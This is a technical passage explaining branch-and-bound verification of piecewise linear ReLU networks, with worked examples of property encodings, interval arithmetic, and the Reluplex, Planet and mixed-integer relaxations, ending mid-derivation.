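# Branch and bound for verifying piecewise linear neural networks: the BaB method and its one-dimensional output sets

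## The verification problem and the idea of branch and bound

Neural network verification means proving or refuting that a network's output has a given property for every input in a region. One way to do this is branch and bound, which splits the region into parts, bounds the network's output on each part, discards the parts where the bound rules out a violation, and keeps splitting the rest. Rudy Bunel and co-authors, most of them at the University of Oxford, developed this approach between 2017 and 2020 for piecewise linear networks, a class that includes every network built from affine layers and the common ReLU activation.

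### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feedforward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector x from the previous layer, computes z = Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b fixed by training, and applies an activation function to each entry of z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(z, 0). A ReLU is active when z is at least 0, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is at most 0, in which case it outputs 0. The final layer normally has no ReLU, so the network's outputs can be positive or negative.

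*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. Its two hidden units receive x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, and the output y is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs. Only the first ReLU contributes when x1 + x2 is positive, giving y = −(x1 + x2), and only the second when it is negative, giving y = x1 + x2. The network therefore computes −|x1 + x2|, whose graph has two flat pieces that meet along a diagonal of the input square.

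Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, with many more pieces. A network is piecewise linear if its input region divides into polyhedra (regions with flat faces) and the network is an affine function on each of them. Convolutions and max-pooling preserve this property, as do batch normalisation and dropout after training, but sigmoid and tanh activations do not. Bunel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most networks in practical use were piecewise linear. That was a fair description of image classifiers at the time, but the transformers behind current language models use softmax and mostly smooth activations, so they are not piecewise linear.

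The region of interest is usually an input box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. A property is a statement about the output that should be true for every input in the box, and a counterexample is an input in the box for which it is false. For the toy network, the property "y is greater than −5" is true because |x1 + x2| never exceeds 4. The property "y is greater than −3" is false because y is −4 at the point (2, 2), which is therefore a counterexample.

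The most familiar case is the robustness of an image classifier. Each pixel of an image that the classifier labels correctly may change by at most a small amount ε, so the possible images fill a box with sides of length 2ε around the original. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the box has 784 dimensions. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the property is that the correct label scores higher than every other label throughout the box. A counterexample is an image in the box that gets another label.

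Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks, which take as input sensor data on the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The clear-of-conflict advisory means that the aircraft can keep its present course. Here the box is a range for each sensor reading. One reasonable property is that the advisory is always clear-of-conflict when the intruder is far enough away. Another is that it is never clear-of-conflict when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

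"Always clear-of-conflict" requires the clear-of-conflict score to be lower than all four other scores, while "never clear-of-conflict" requires at least one of the other four to be lower. Bunel and colleagues allow any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", because a few layers added to the network can turn the combination into a condition on a single number.

### Testing, soundness and completeness

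Testing a network on a million inputs from the box without finding a failure shows only that the property holds for those inputs, and the box contains far too many others to try. Checking only the corners doesn't work either, because the image box above has 2^784 of them and the worst input need not be a corner. For example, a network that computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is |x|, on the interval from −1 to 1 has its lowest output at 0, in the middle. Gradient descent finds bad inputs faster than random sampling does, but it isn't guaranteed to stop at the lowest output. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". One failing input refutes a property, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. To prove the property, a verifier has to show that no counterexample can exist.

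The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) gives the standard vocabulary for such guarantees. A verifier returns one of three answers: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. A sound and complete verifier that also terminates, meaning that it always finishes after finitely many steps, always correctly returns "holds" or "violated".

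Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box, along with some it cannot. If the property is true of this whole set, it is true of the real outputs, so "holds" is a safe answer. If the property fails somewhere in the set, the failure may occur only at outputs the network cannot produce, so the verifier cannot conclude anything.

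Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" differently from the survey. They call an algorithm unsound if it can only prove some false properties false, as a search for adversarial examples does. Under the survey's definition, such a search is incomplete, but it is sound if it returns "unknown" when it finds nothing, because it never wrongly returns "holds". The difference has no practical effect for complete verifiers, the kind that Bunel and colleagues study, because they determine whether each property is true or false.

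### Why the problem is hard

If a network had no ReLUs, checking a linear inequality on its output over a box would be a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which solvers handle routinely. A ReLU is only piecewise linear, but fixing its state as active or inactive makes it linear. Fixing it as active constrains its input to be at least 0 and sets its output equal to its input. Fixing it as inactive constrains its input to be at most 0 and sets its output to 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the check for that combination of states is an LP.

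The toy network's two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states. With the first active and the second inactive, the LP minimises −(x1 + x2) over the half of the square where x1 + x2 is at least 0, and its minimum is −4, at (2, 2). The reverse combination also gives −4, at (−2, −2). The other two combinations are possible only on the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0, where the output is 0. The lowest value over all four LPs is −4, which proves that y stays above −5.

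With N ReLUs there are up to 2^N combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. The number of cases to check is often smaller, because some ReLUs cannot change state inside the box. If both toy inputs range from 1 to 2, then x1 + x2 lies between 2 and 4, so the first ReLU is always active, the second is always inactive, and a single LP is enough. A ReLU is unfixed if the known limits on its input allow both states, and only unfixed ReLUs multiply the cases. Even so, Katz and colleagues report that solvers that enumerate the cases face exponential growth in practice as well as in theory. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

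A cleverer method is unlikely to escape this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which places it among the problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm and most computer scientists expect that none exists. A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a logical formula with m clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or". Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 1 − x for the negation of x. For a clause with terms p, q and r, one ReLU suffices to compute

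1 − max(1 − p − q − r, 0),

which is 1 if any of the terms is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. One more ReLU per variable computes x − max(2x − 1, 0), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the output be the sum of the clause values minus the sum of these penalties. This output never exceeds m, and it equals m exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is below m everywhere in the box" is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone with a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would have a fast solver for 3-SAT.

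This result concerns the worst case. The networks people want to verify do not come from such a construction, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

### The idea of branch and bound

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch and bound in 1960 for integer programming, where some variables of a linear program must be whole numbers. As in network verification, each choice of whole numbers leaves an easy problem, but there are far too many choices to try one by one. For a network, a verifier starts by computing a lower bound on the output over the whole box. If the bound is high enough to prove the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it branches, either by cutting the box in two or by fixing one ReLU as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. It then bounds the output again on each subproblem, where the bound is usually tighter because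 fewer ReLUs remain unfixed. If a subproblem's bound is good enough, the verifier discards it, along with every combination of ReLU states inside it. With 20 ReLUs still unfixed, a single bound can rule out up to about a million combinations. The verifier also runs the network on actual inputs from the subproblems, and if one of them violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample. The method saves time when good bounds come early, but in the worst case the verifier can't discard anything until nearly every ReLU is fixed, which leaves it with exponentially many combinations to check.

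### The papers and the three meanings of "BaB"

Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski (2001) with the first proposal for verifying neural networks, which covered simple networks with one hidden layer. Two verifiers for ReLU networks followed in 2017: Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, and Planet, by Rüdiger Ehlers. Both build on satisfiability solvers extended to handle linear arithmetic. In November 2017 Bunel and co-authors posted a preprint that compared the existing verifiers, and by May 2018 they had revised it around a common framework.

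That revision led to a 2018 NeurIPS paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, in which Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound. Designers can therefore interchange the parts of these methods, for example by keeping Planet's way of computing bounds and replacing its way of splitting. The longer 2020 paper, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, added a rule for choosing which ReLU to split, aimed at convolutional networks with many inputs, and new data sets for testing it. The survey by Liu and colleagues, published the same year, classifies verifiers by their use of reachability analysis, optimisation and search, and provides simple implementations of them in Julia.

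The name "BaB" has three meanings across these papers. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, it abbreviates "branch and bound" and covers a family of algorithms that includes Reluplex and Planet.

In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, "BaB" refers to the branch-and-bound variant that cuts the input box in half along its longest edge. The text of the 2018 paper calls this variant BaB-input, but the figures and tables label it BaB. The experiments compare it with three other variants. BaBSB also cuts the box, but chooses the edge with the most improvement according to a quick estimate. reluBaB splits on ReLU states in a fixed order, and BaBSR, new in 2020, ranks the ReLUs by a score. The running times reported for BaB therefore apply only to longest-edge cutting and do not indicate how BaBSR would perform on the same network.

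The survey's BaB is a simplified version of the longest-edge variant. According to Liu and colleagues, it takes a box of inputs and a one-dimensional output set, which is an interval in which the network's single output must lie. It estimates both the smallest and the largest output and compares them with the interval, whereas Bunel and colleagues need only the smallest. The survey's program bounds the inputs of the hidden units with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than the LPs that Bunel and colleagues solve for tighter bounds. It computes actual outputs at three points in each box, the centre and two opposite corners, while the 2018 implementation sampled points at random.

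## Turning a property into a condition on one number

Some of the properties above involve one inequality, and others involve four joined by "and" or "or". A lower bound applies to a single quantity, so Bunel and colleagues rewrite every property in a canonical form before the search begins. In this form the network has one output, f, and the property is that f is positive for every input in the box. The property is true exactly when the minimum of f over the box is positive.

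### A single inequality

Many properties have the form c·y > b, where y is the vector of the network's outputs, c is a vector of weights and b is a number. To rewrite such a property, add a layer with a single unit that has weights c and bias −b. The unit computes

f = c·y − b,

which is positive exactly when the inequality is true. An inequality in the other direction, c·y < b, becomes b − c·y > 0.

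This rewriting leaves the network's ReLUs unchanged. The original network ends in an affine layer, y = Wx + v, so the new layer merges with it into a single affine layer, f = (cᵀW)x + (c·v − b).

For the toy network, whose output is −|x1 + x2|, the property "y is greater than −5" gives f = y + 5 = 5 − |x1 + x2|. Its minimum over the box is 1, so the property is true. The property "y is greater than −3" gives f = 3 − |x1 + x2|, with a minimum of −1 at (2, 2), the counterexample found earlier. The margin is the minimum of f. Its sign shows whether the property is true, but its size depends on how the inequality is written. For example, 2y > −10 is the same property as y > −5 but has a margin of 2 instead of 1, so margins are comparable only between properties on the same scale.

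If the minimum of f is exactly 0, whether the property holds depends on whether its inequality is strict. The box includes its edges and f is continuous, so some input attains the minimum. At that input c·y = b, which makes the strict property c·y > b false and leaves the non-strict property c·y ≥ b true. A counterexample to a strict property is therefore any input with f ≤ 0, which is the condition Bunel and colleagues impose in their search, while a counterexample to a non-strict property needs f < 0. Both cases use the same added layer and differ only in the final test.

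This boundary causes numerical errors in practice. Bunel and colleagues tried several encodings of the problem for a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Some encodings required only that f ≤ 0, so the solver stopped as soon as it found a point where f = 0. On a data set about vehicle collisions, some of those points weren't valid counterexamples, because of rounding with the large constants in the encoding. The invalid counterexamples disappeared when the solver minimised f and stopped early only at a negative value.

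### "And", "or" and "not"

For a property with several inequalities, let fᵢ = cᵢ·y − bᵢ be the term for the i-th inequality. A conjunction ("and") becomes the minimum of its terms, because they are all positive exactly when the smallest is. A disjunction ("or") becomes the maximum, because at least one term is positive exactly when the largest is. The same rules apply to nested formulas, so "(A and B) or C" becomes max(min(a, b), c).

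The ACAS Xu properties are a good illustration. Let y0 be the clear-of-conflict score and y1 to y4 the other four, where the lowest score wins. "Always clear-of-conflict" becomes

g = min(y1 − y0, y2 − y0, y3 − y0, y4 − y0) > 0.

The property "never clear-of-conflict" becomes max(y0 − y1, y0 − y2, y0 − y3, y0 − y4) > 0, and this maximum equals −g. So on a given box, the first property is true if g is positive everywhere, and the second is true if g is negative everywhere. If g changes sign inside the box, both are false.

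Negation turns c·y > b into c·y ≤ b, and moving it inside a bracket swaps "and" with "or". These rules also cover conditional statements, since "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) gives an example from a classifier of clothing images: if the network labels an image a coat, its score for "pullover" is not less than its score for "sneaker". The network fails to label the image a coat if some other label scores at least as high as "coat". The whole statement is therefore max(y_pullover − y_sneaker, m) ≥ 0, where m is the largest value of y_j − y_coat over the other labels j.

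A single number can't always distinguish strict from non-strict inequalities. When p and q are both 0, "p > 0 or q ≥ 0" is true and "p > 0 or q > 0" is false, but max(p, q) is 0 for both. A verifier that tests only the sign therefore has to treat every inequality in a mixed formula as strict, which risks rejecting a true property, or every one as non-strict, which risks accepting a false one.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this rewriting works for every specification in quantifier-free linear arithmetic, which means any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" that contains no further "for every" or "there exists". They reduce each specification to whether any input brings the output of a single-output network to 0 or above. Their sign is the opposite of Bunel's because their specification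 describes the behaviour to look for, which is usually a violation. Others had already relied on the equivalence, but Isac and colleagues knew of no earlier formal reduction.

The inequalities may also involve the network's inputs. If an input x has lower bound l, then x − l is never negative, so ReLU(x − l) + l equals x. A chain of such units carries x unchanged to the last layer, where a condition such as y > x is an ordinary linear inequality.

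### The survey's output sets

Liu and colleagues start from a set in which the output vector must lie. If the set consists of all y with Cy ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C gives one inequality, they add a linear layer with weights C and bias −d and then a layer that takes the maximum:

y′ = max(Cy − d) ≤ 0.

Each entry of Cy − d is the amount by which the output exceeds one limit, so y′ is the largest excess. This is the canonical form for a conjunction with the sign reversed, since −y′ is the minimum of the terms d − Cy. The inequality is non-strict because the survey's polytopes (intersections of half-spaces) include their boundaries by default. The survey makes an exception for robustness, where the correct label must score strictly higher than the others. This matters only when two labels tie for the highest score, which the strict version counts as a failure.

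The survey's table of methods lists BaB as "HR/HR(1-D)", meaning that its input set is a hyperrectangle (HR) and its output set is a one-dimensional hyperrectangle, or interval. Sherlock, a verifier that alternates between local and global search, has the same entry. Reluplex and Planet are listed as "HR/PC", where PC stands for the complement of a polytope. An output lies in that complement if it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities, so both verifiers accept a disjunction of conditions directly.

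According to a footnote to the table, a few extra layers can always reduce a network with several outputs to one whose single output indicates whether the original constraint is satisfied. The one-dimensional restriction therefore limits how a user can state a property without narrowing the range of properties that BaB can decide.

Requiring the inputs to form a box is no more serious a limitation. Suppose the property only has to hold for inputs in the box that satisfy a·x ≤ b. Then it is enough to prove max(a·x − b, f) > 0 on the whole box. The first term is positive only where a·x > b, so f must be positive wherever the property has to hold.

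An interval output set [lo, hi] takes two checks. The network's output y stays inside the interval if

y − lo ≥ 0 and hi − y ≥ 0

for every input, which means that the minimum of y is at least lo and its maximum is at most hi. For the toy network and the interval [−5, 1], the minimum of y + 5 is 1 and the minimum of 1 − y is also 1, so both checks succeed. The canonical form needs only the first kind of check, because its output set is the half-line above 0. A hyperrectangle in the survey has a centre and a finite radius, so a user who wants a half-line has to pick a value of hi that the network cannot exceed. How the survey's BaB estimates both ends of the output range is a matter for a later section.

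### Building a maximum from ReLUs

Some verifiers accept only affine layers and ReLUs, so the maximum must be built from these, using the identity max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. The ReLU outputs p − q when p is larger, which makes the sum p, and outputs 0 otherwise, which makes the sum q.

In a plain feedforward network every unit in a hidden layer passes through a ReLU, and q would lose its negative values on the way. Bunel and colleagues get around this with a lower bound l_q on q:

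max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l_q) + l_q.

Since q − l_q is never negative, the extra ReLU is always active and returns q − l_q. It never needs to be split, so the maximum adds only one ReLU that can be unfixed, the one that compares p with q. The bound l_q can be loose, but it must be valid. If q fell below it, the formula would return a value above the true maximum, and a verifier might prove a false disjunction.

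For more than two terms, the construction compares them in pairs and repeats this with the larger values until one remains. The maximum of four terms, for example, is the maximum of two pairwise maxima. In general, k terms need k − 1 comparisons. The same construction also gives a minimum, because min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q).

Consider a classifier with three labels, the first of which is correct. Robustness requires y1 > y2 and y1 > y3, so

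f = min(y1 − y2, y1 − y3) = −max(y2 − y1, y3 − y1).

Let l be a lower bound on y3 − y1. The formula for the maximum then gives

f = −ReLU(y2 − y3) − ReLU(y3 − y1 − l) − l.

The complete encoding adds two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden units receive y2 − y3 and y3 − y1 − l, and the output unit weights each by −1 and has bias −l. As before, the first added layer merges with the last layer of the original network. For example, take l = −10 and the scores (3, 1, 2). The hidden units receive −1 and 9, so they output 0 and 9, and f = −0 − 9 + 10 = 1. This is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. With the scores (3, 4, 2), the hidden units output 2 and 9, and f = −1, because the second label scores higher than the first.

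A digit classifier with ten labels has nine incorrect labels for each image, so the property requires eight comparisons in four rounds. These add eight ReLUs, a small addition to the 1,226 in the smaller of the two convolutional digit classifiers in Bunel's experiments. But the added ReLUs are at the end of the network, where any looseness in bounding them directly loosens the bound on f.

Verifiers can also handle a maximum directly. Planet can split into one case for each term that could be the largest, and a mixed-integer solver can mark the largest term using one 0-or-1 variable per term. Bunel and colleagues used the 0-or-1 encoding for their mixed-integer baseline on the digit classifiers. For the other methods, they converted the maximum to ReLUs, which is conceptually more complicated but performed better.

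### Separate or joint checks

The canonical form lets one procedure handle any property. Bunel and colleagues present this as its advantage over the work of Katz and colleagues, who had to split complex properties into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues also note that the rewriting does not make the problem easier to solve. Whether to combine a property's clauses is therefore a practical choice, and the answer differs for clauses joined by "and" and clauses joined by "or".

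A verifier can check a conjunction one clause at a time, because "A and B are true for every input" means the same as "A is true for every input, and B is true for every input". Each check adds a single affine unit and no ReLU, and a counterexample to any clause refutes the whole property. However, k clauses can take k searches through the same network, which repeat much of the work on the hidden layers. A verifier can avoid this repetition by running one search and computing a separate lower bound for each clause on each subproblem. The smallest of these bounds is a valid lower bound on the minimum over all clauses, so the verifier can discard the subproblem once all of them are positive.

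Checking each clause separately is not always enough to decide a disjunction. Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and the property "x > 0 or 0.5 − x > 0". The canonical output max(x, 0.5 − x) is lowest at x = 0.25, where both terms equal 0.25, so the property is true with a margin of 0.25. Yet the first clause is false at x = −1 and the second is false at x = 1. Neither input is a counterexample, because a counterexample to a disjunction must violate every clause at the same input. Separate checks can prove a disjunction if one of its clauses holds throughout the box, but if they all fail, the disjunction may still be true or false.

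One can rewrite a mixed formula as a conjunction of disjunctions, such as "(A or B) and (C or D)", then check each bracket separately, using a maximum inside it. But a disjunction of n pairs, "(A1 and B1) or … or (An and Bn)", expands into 2^n brackets, so a nested minimum and maximum is far more compact in that case.

Combining the clauses of a conjunction can also weaken the bounds. Take x between −0.9 and 0.9 and the property "1 + x > 0 and 1 − x > 0". Separate checks give a minimum of 0.1 for each clause. The joint version is

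f = min(1 + x, 1 − x) = 1 − x − ReLU(−2x),

which has the same true minimum of 0.1. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, finds that 1 − x is at least 0.1 and that ReLU(−2x) is at most 1.8. It concludes that f is at least 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7, which proves nothing. The two extremes belong to opposite ends of the box, x = 0.9 and x = −0.9, and never occur together. Branch and bound can still prove the property with these bounds by halving the interval repeatedly, but it takes five cuts and eleven boxes to do what two trivial checks had already done.

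The triangle relaxation does much better here. It replaces the ReLU with the smallest convex region containing its graph, so ReLU(−2x) is at most 0.9 − x on this range. Subtracting that bound from 1 − x leaves 0.1, because the x terms cancel.

The cancellation depends on the clauses changing in opposite directions as the input changes. With two inputs between −0.9 and 0.9 and the property "1 + x1 > 0 and 1 + x2 > 0", the joint output is f = 1 + x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). The relaxation allows the ReLU to be as high as (x2 − x1 + 1.8)/2, so the lower bound on f is 0.1 + (x1 + x2)/2. This bound falls to −0.8 at x1 = x2 = −0.9, while checking the clauses separately again gives 0.1. A single split on the added ReLU fixes the loose bound. When the ReLU is active, f is 1 + x1, and when it is inactive, f is 1 + x2, so each branch reduces to one of the original clauses.

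The table compares the lower bounds for these two conjunctions and the disjunction above. For the disjunction, the entry under separate checks is the larger of the two clause minima.

| Canonical output | True minimum | Separate checks | Joint, interval arithmetic | Joint, triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1 + x, 1 − x) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| min(1 + x1, 1 + x2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
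| max(x, 0.5 − x) | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The triangle relaxation is exact for the disjunction because it admits ReLU outputs that are too high but none that are too low. The maximum that encodes a disjunction adds its ReLU to f, so minimising f pushes the ReLU down to its true value. The minimum that encodes a conjunction subtracts its ReLU, so minimising f pushes the ReLU up to values the real network can't produce. With LP bounds, joining the clauses of a disjunction therefore doesn't loosen the bound any further than relaxing the earlier layers already has, while joining the clauses of a conjunction can loosen it a good deal.

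### How current tools state and combine clauses

Most verifiers now read properties in a common format, VNN-LIB, which the annual verification competition VNN-COMP adopted in its second edition. A VNN-LIB file describes a property's counterexamples. The three-label robustness property above appears as "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1", and the verifier proves robustness by showing that no input in the box satisfies this condition. These files are easy to misread because negating the property turns its "and" into an "or".

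Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition's specifications are disjunctions of conjunctions, for both inputs and outputs. This is the negation of a conjunction of disjunctions, so the format suits the division of labour described above. A verifier can check the disjuncts one at a time, but it has to consider the inequalities within each disjunct together, because a counterexample must satisfy all of them.

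The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no formal definition, and solvers implemented incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies a grammar with "and", "or" and both strict and non-strict comparisons, and defines a query as the question of whether some input satisfies all the assertions. The language also allows products of variables, which go beyond the canonical form for piecewise linear networks. A condition such as y1·y2 > 1 isn't piecewise linear, so no finite stack of affine and ReLU layers can express it exactly.

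Version 2.0 also covers properties that compare several runs of a network, such as monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. The canonical form can express this with two copies of the network. One copy receives x and the other x + d, where d is an extra non-negative input, and f is the difference between their outputs. Users of the first version had to merge the copies themselves before verification. Roy and colleagues object to this because a solver cannot share bounds between the merged copies, and because the file it verifies is no longer the file that will run. In the new version, users can declare two networks in a query and state that they are equal.

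Existing tools take both approaches to multiple clauses. The DNNV framework of Shriver and colleagues supports 13 verifiers, including BaB and BaBSB. It translates a property into a set of simpler problems that are together equivalent to it, by adding layers that classify each output as a violation or a non-violation. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a related tool, DNNF, which uses the same kind of reduction and then searches the resulting problems for adversarial examples. DNNF can therefore refute a property but cannot prove one.

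David Shriver's newer verifier, Agate, combines all the subproblems into a single model. It then applies interval bounds and splits the input box, the same combination that needed eleven boxes in the one-variable example. Agate came last of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. This is weak evidence against joint encoding, because Shriver attributes the result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples and describes the tool as an early implementation.

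Research on branch and bound itself has largely kept the reduction to a single number. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses every output specification as the requirement that a function of the network's outputs be positive. For robustness, this function is the smallest gap between the correct label's output and any other label's output, as in the canonical form.

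The boundary at 0 still causes disputes. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that satisfied the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the outputs miss the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that claims to have proved the property.

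## Computing bounds on a subproblem

For each subproblem, branch and bound needs upper and lower bounds on the minimum of the canonical output. A positive lower bound lets the verifier discard the subproblem, and an upper bound of 0 or less means the verifier has found a counterexample.

The toy network −|x1 + x2| is too easy to show how the bounding methods differ. The triangle relaxation gives its exact minimum of −4 on the whole box, which proves y > −5 without any branching. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which cannot be right because the network outputs −4 at (2, 2).) Changing one sign and shrinking the box gives a harder example, which the rest of the report uses:

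y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

The property is y > −2.6, so the canonical output is g = y + 2.6. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, and h1 and h2 their outputs. When both ReLUs are active, y = −2x1. The lowest output is −2, which the network reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. The minimum of g is therefore 0.6, and the property is true.

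### Upper bounds from evaluated inputs

Running the network on any input in the subproblem gives an upper bound on the minimum, because the minimum cannot be higher than the output at any point in the subproblem. At (0.5, 0.2), for example, the ReLUs output 0.7 and 0.3, so g is 1.6 and the minimum is at most 1.6. If the subproblem fixes some ReLU states, the output is a valid upper bound only if the input produces those states. An input that produces other states still refutes the property if it lies in the original box and its output is 0 or less.

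The hard part is finding inputs with low outputs. In BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB, Bunel and colleagues sample points at random. This takes little compute, but in a box with hundreds of dimensions, random points rarely fall near the worst input. For BaBSR, they reuse the lower-bound computation. Minimising a relaxation with an LP solver gives a value for every variable, including the network's inputs, and those input values are a natural point to try because the relaxed output is lowest there.

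Only the input part of the LP solution is useful for computing an upper bound. On the running network, the triangle relaxation reaches its minimum at inputs such as (1, 0), where the LP sets h1 and h2 to 1.5 and g to −0.4. Running the network on (1, 0) gives h1 = h2 = 1 and g = 0.6, which happens to be the exact minimum. A verifier that took −0.4 as an upper bound would report a counterexample that does not exist.

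Some verifiers compute a lower bound as a linear function of the inputs, without an LP solver. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) run the network on the corner of the input box where that function is lowest. The signs of the function's coefficients determine the corner, so finding it takes almost no time. They also run an adversarial attack before verification, since disproving a badly violated property may not require any lower bounds.

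### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest lower bound comes from carrying a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. Suppose a layer computes z = Wh + b and each entry of h lies between the matching entries of l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then the limits on z are

lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The lower bound on a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). Computing the bounds for the whole network takes about as much work as running it a few times.

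On the running network, z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The output y is then at least −4, and g is at least −1.4. The limits on z1 and z2 are exact, as they always are for the first hidden layer when the inputs range over a box. The bound on y is loose because interval arithmetic adds the two ReLUs' maximum outputs as if one input could produce both, but the first ReLU outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, reduces this looseness by propagating linear expressions in the inputs instead of numbers.

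### Relaxing each ReLU separately

A linear program can represent how the hidden units depend on the inputs. It encodes the input box and the affine layers exactly, and replaces the equation h = max(z, 0) of each unfixed ReLU with linear inequalities. All values the network can actually take satisfy these inequalities, so the LP minimum is never above the true minimum.

Reluplex uses the inequalities

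h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u.

Instead of minimising the output, Reluplex adds the condition for a counterexample, f ≤ 0, to the linear constraints and checks whether they still have a solution. No solution exists exactly when the minimum of the corresponding LP is positive, so the two tests discard the same subproblems.

On the running network, Reluplex's relaxation gives the same bound as interval arithmetic, −1.4, because it allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at any input. But it can be much better when a ReLU's output has a positive weight, as in the encoding of a disjunction. The previous section's max(x, 0.5 − x) becomes ReLU(2x − 0.5) + 0.5 − x, for which Reluplex's relaxation gives the exact minimum of 0.25, compared with −0.5 from interval arithmetic.

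Planet uses the same two lower inequalities and replaces the flat upper limit with a sloping line:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), the end points of the ReLU's graph. Together with h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, it encloses the triangle relaxation from the previous section, whose third corner is at (0, 0). For l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle has an area of 2, compared with 6 for Reluplex's region and 8 for the rectangle of interval arithmetic.

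In the running network the sloping lines are h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Their sum is

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

because z1 + z2 = 2x1. The right-hand side is at most 3, so g is at least −0.4. That is a full unit better than the other two bounds but still below 0, and the verifier has to branch.

Planet can also relax a maximum without first converting it to ReLUs. If the terms p₁ to p_k have lower limits l₁ to l_k, it requires the maximum to be at least each term and at most the largest lᵢ plus the sum of all the differences pᵢ − lᵢ. Neither this relaxation nor the ReLU encoding is always tighter. For two terms p and q between −1 and 1, Planet's upper limit on the maximum is p + q + 1, while the ReLU encoding with triangles gives (p + q)/2 + 1, which is tighter when p + q is positive. In robustness properties, each term is a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score,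 and minimising f pushes the maximum of these terms up. This may partly explain why converting to ReLUs worked better for Bunel and colleagues.

### The exact encoding and its connection to the triangle

One extra variable per ReLU makes the encoding exact. Let δ be 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active. Bunel and colleagues use the following constraints, which they take from Tjeng and Tedrake:

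h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ is 0 or 1.

The two values of δ correspond to the two states of a ReLU. When δ = 0, the third constraint gives h = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. When δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z. Combined with the second constraint, h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. A mixed-integer solver that minimises f under these constraints finds the true minimum, but it may have to try exponentially many settings of the δ variables.

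Now let δ take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, the highest possible h is the smaller of uδ and z − l(1 − δ). The first expression rises as δ increases and the second falls, because l is negative, so the best δ makes them equal:

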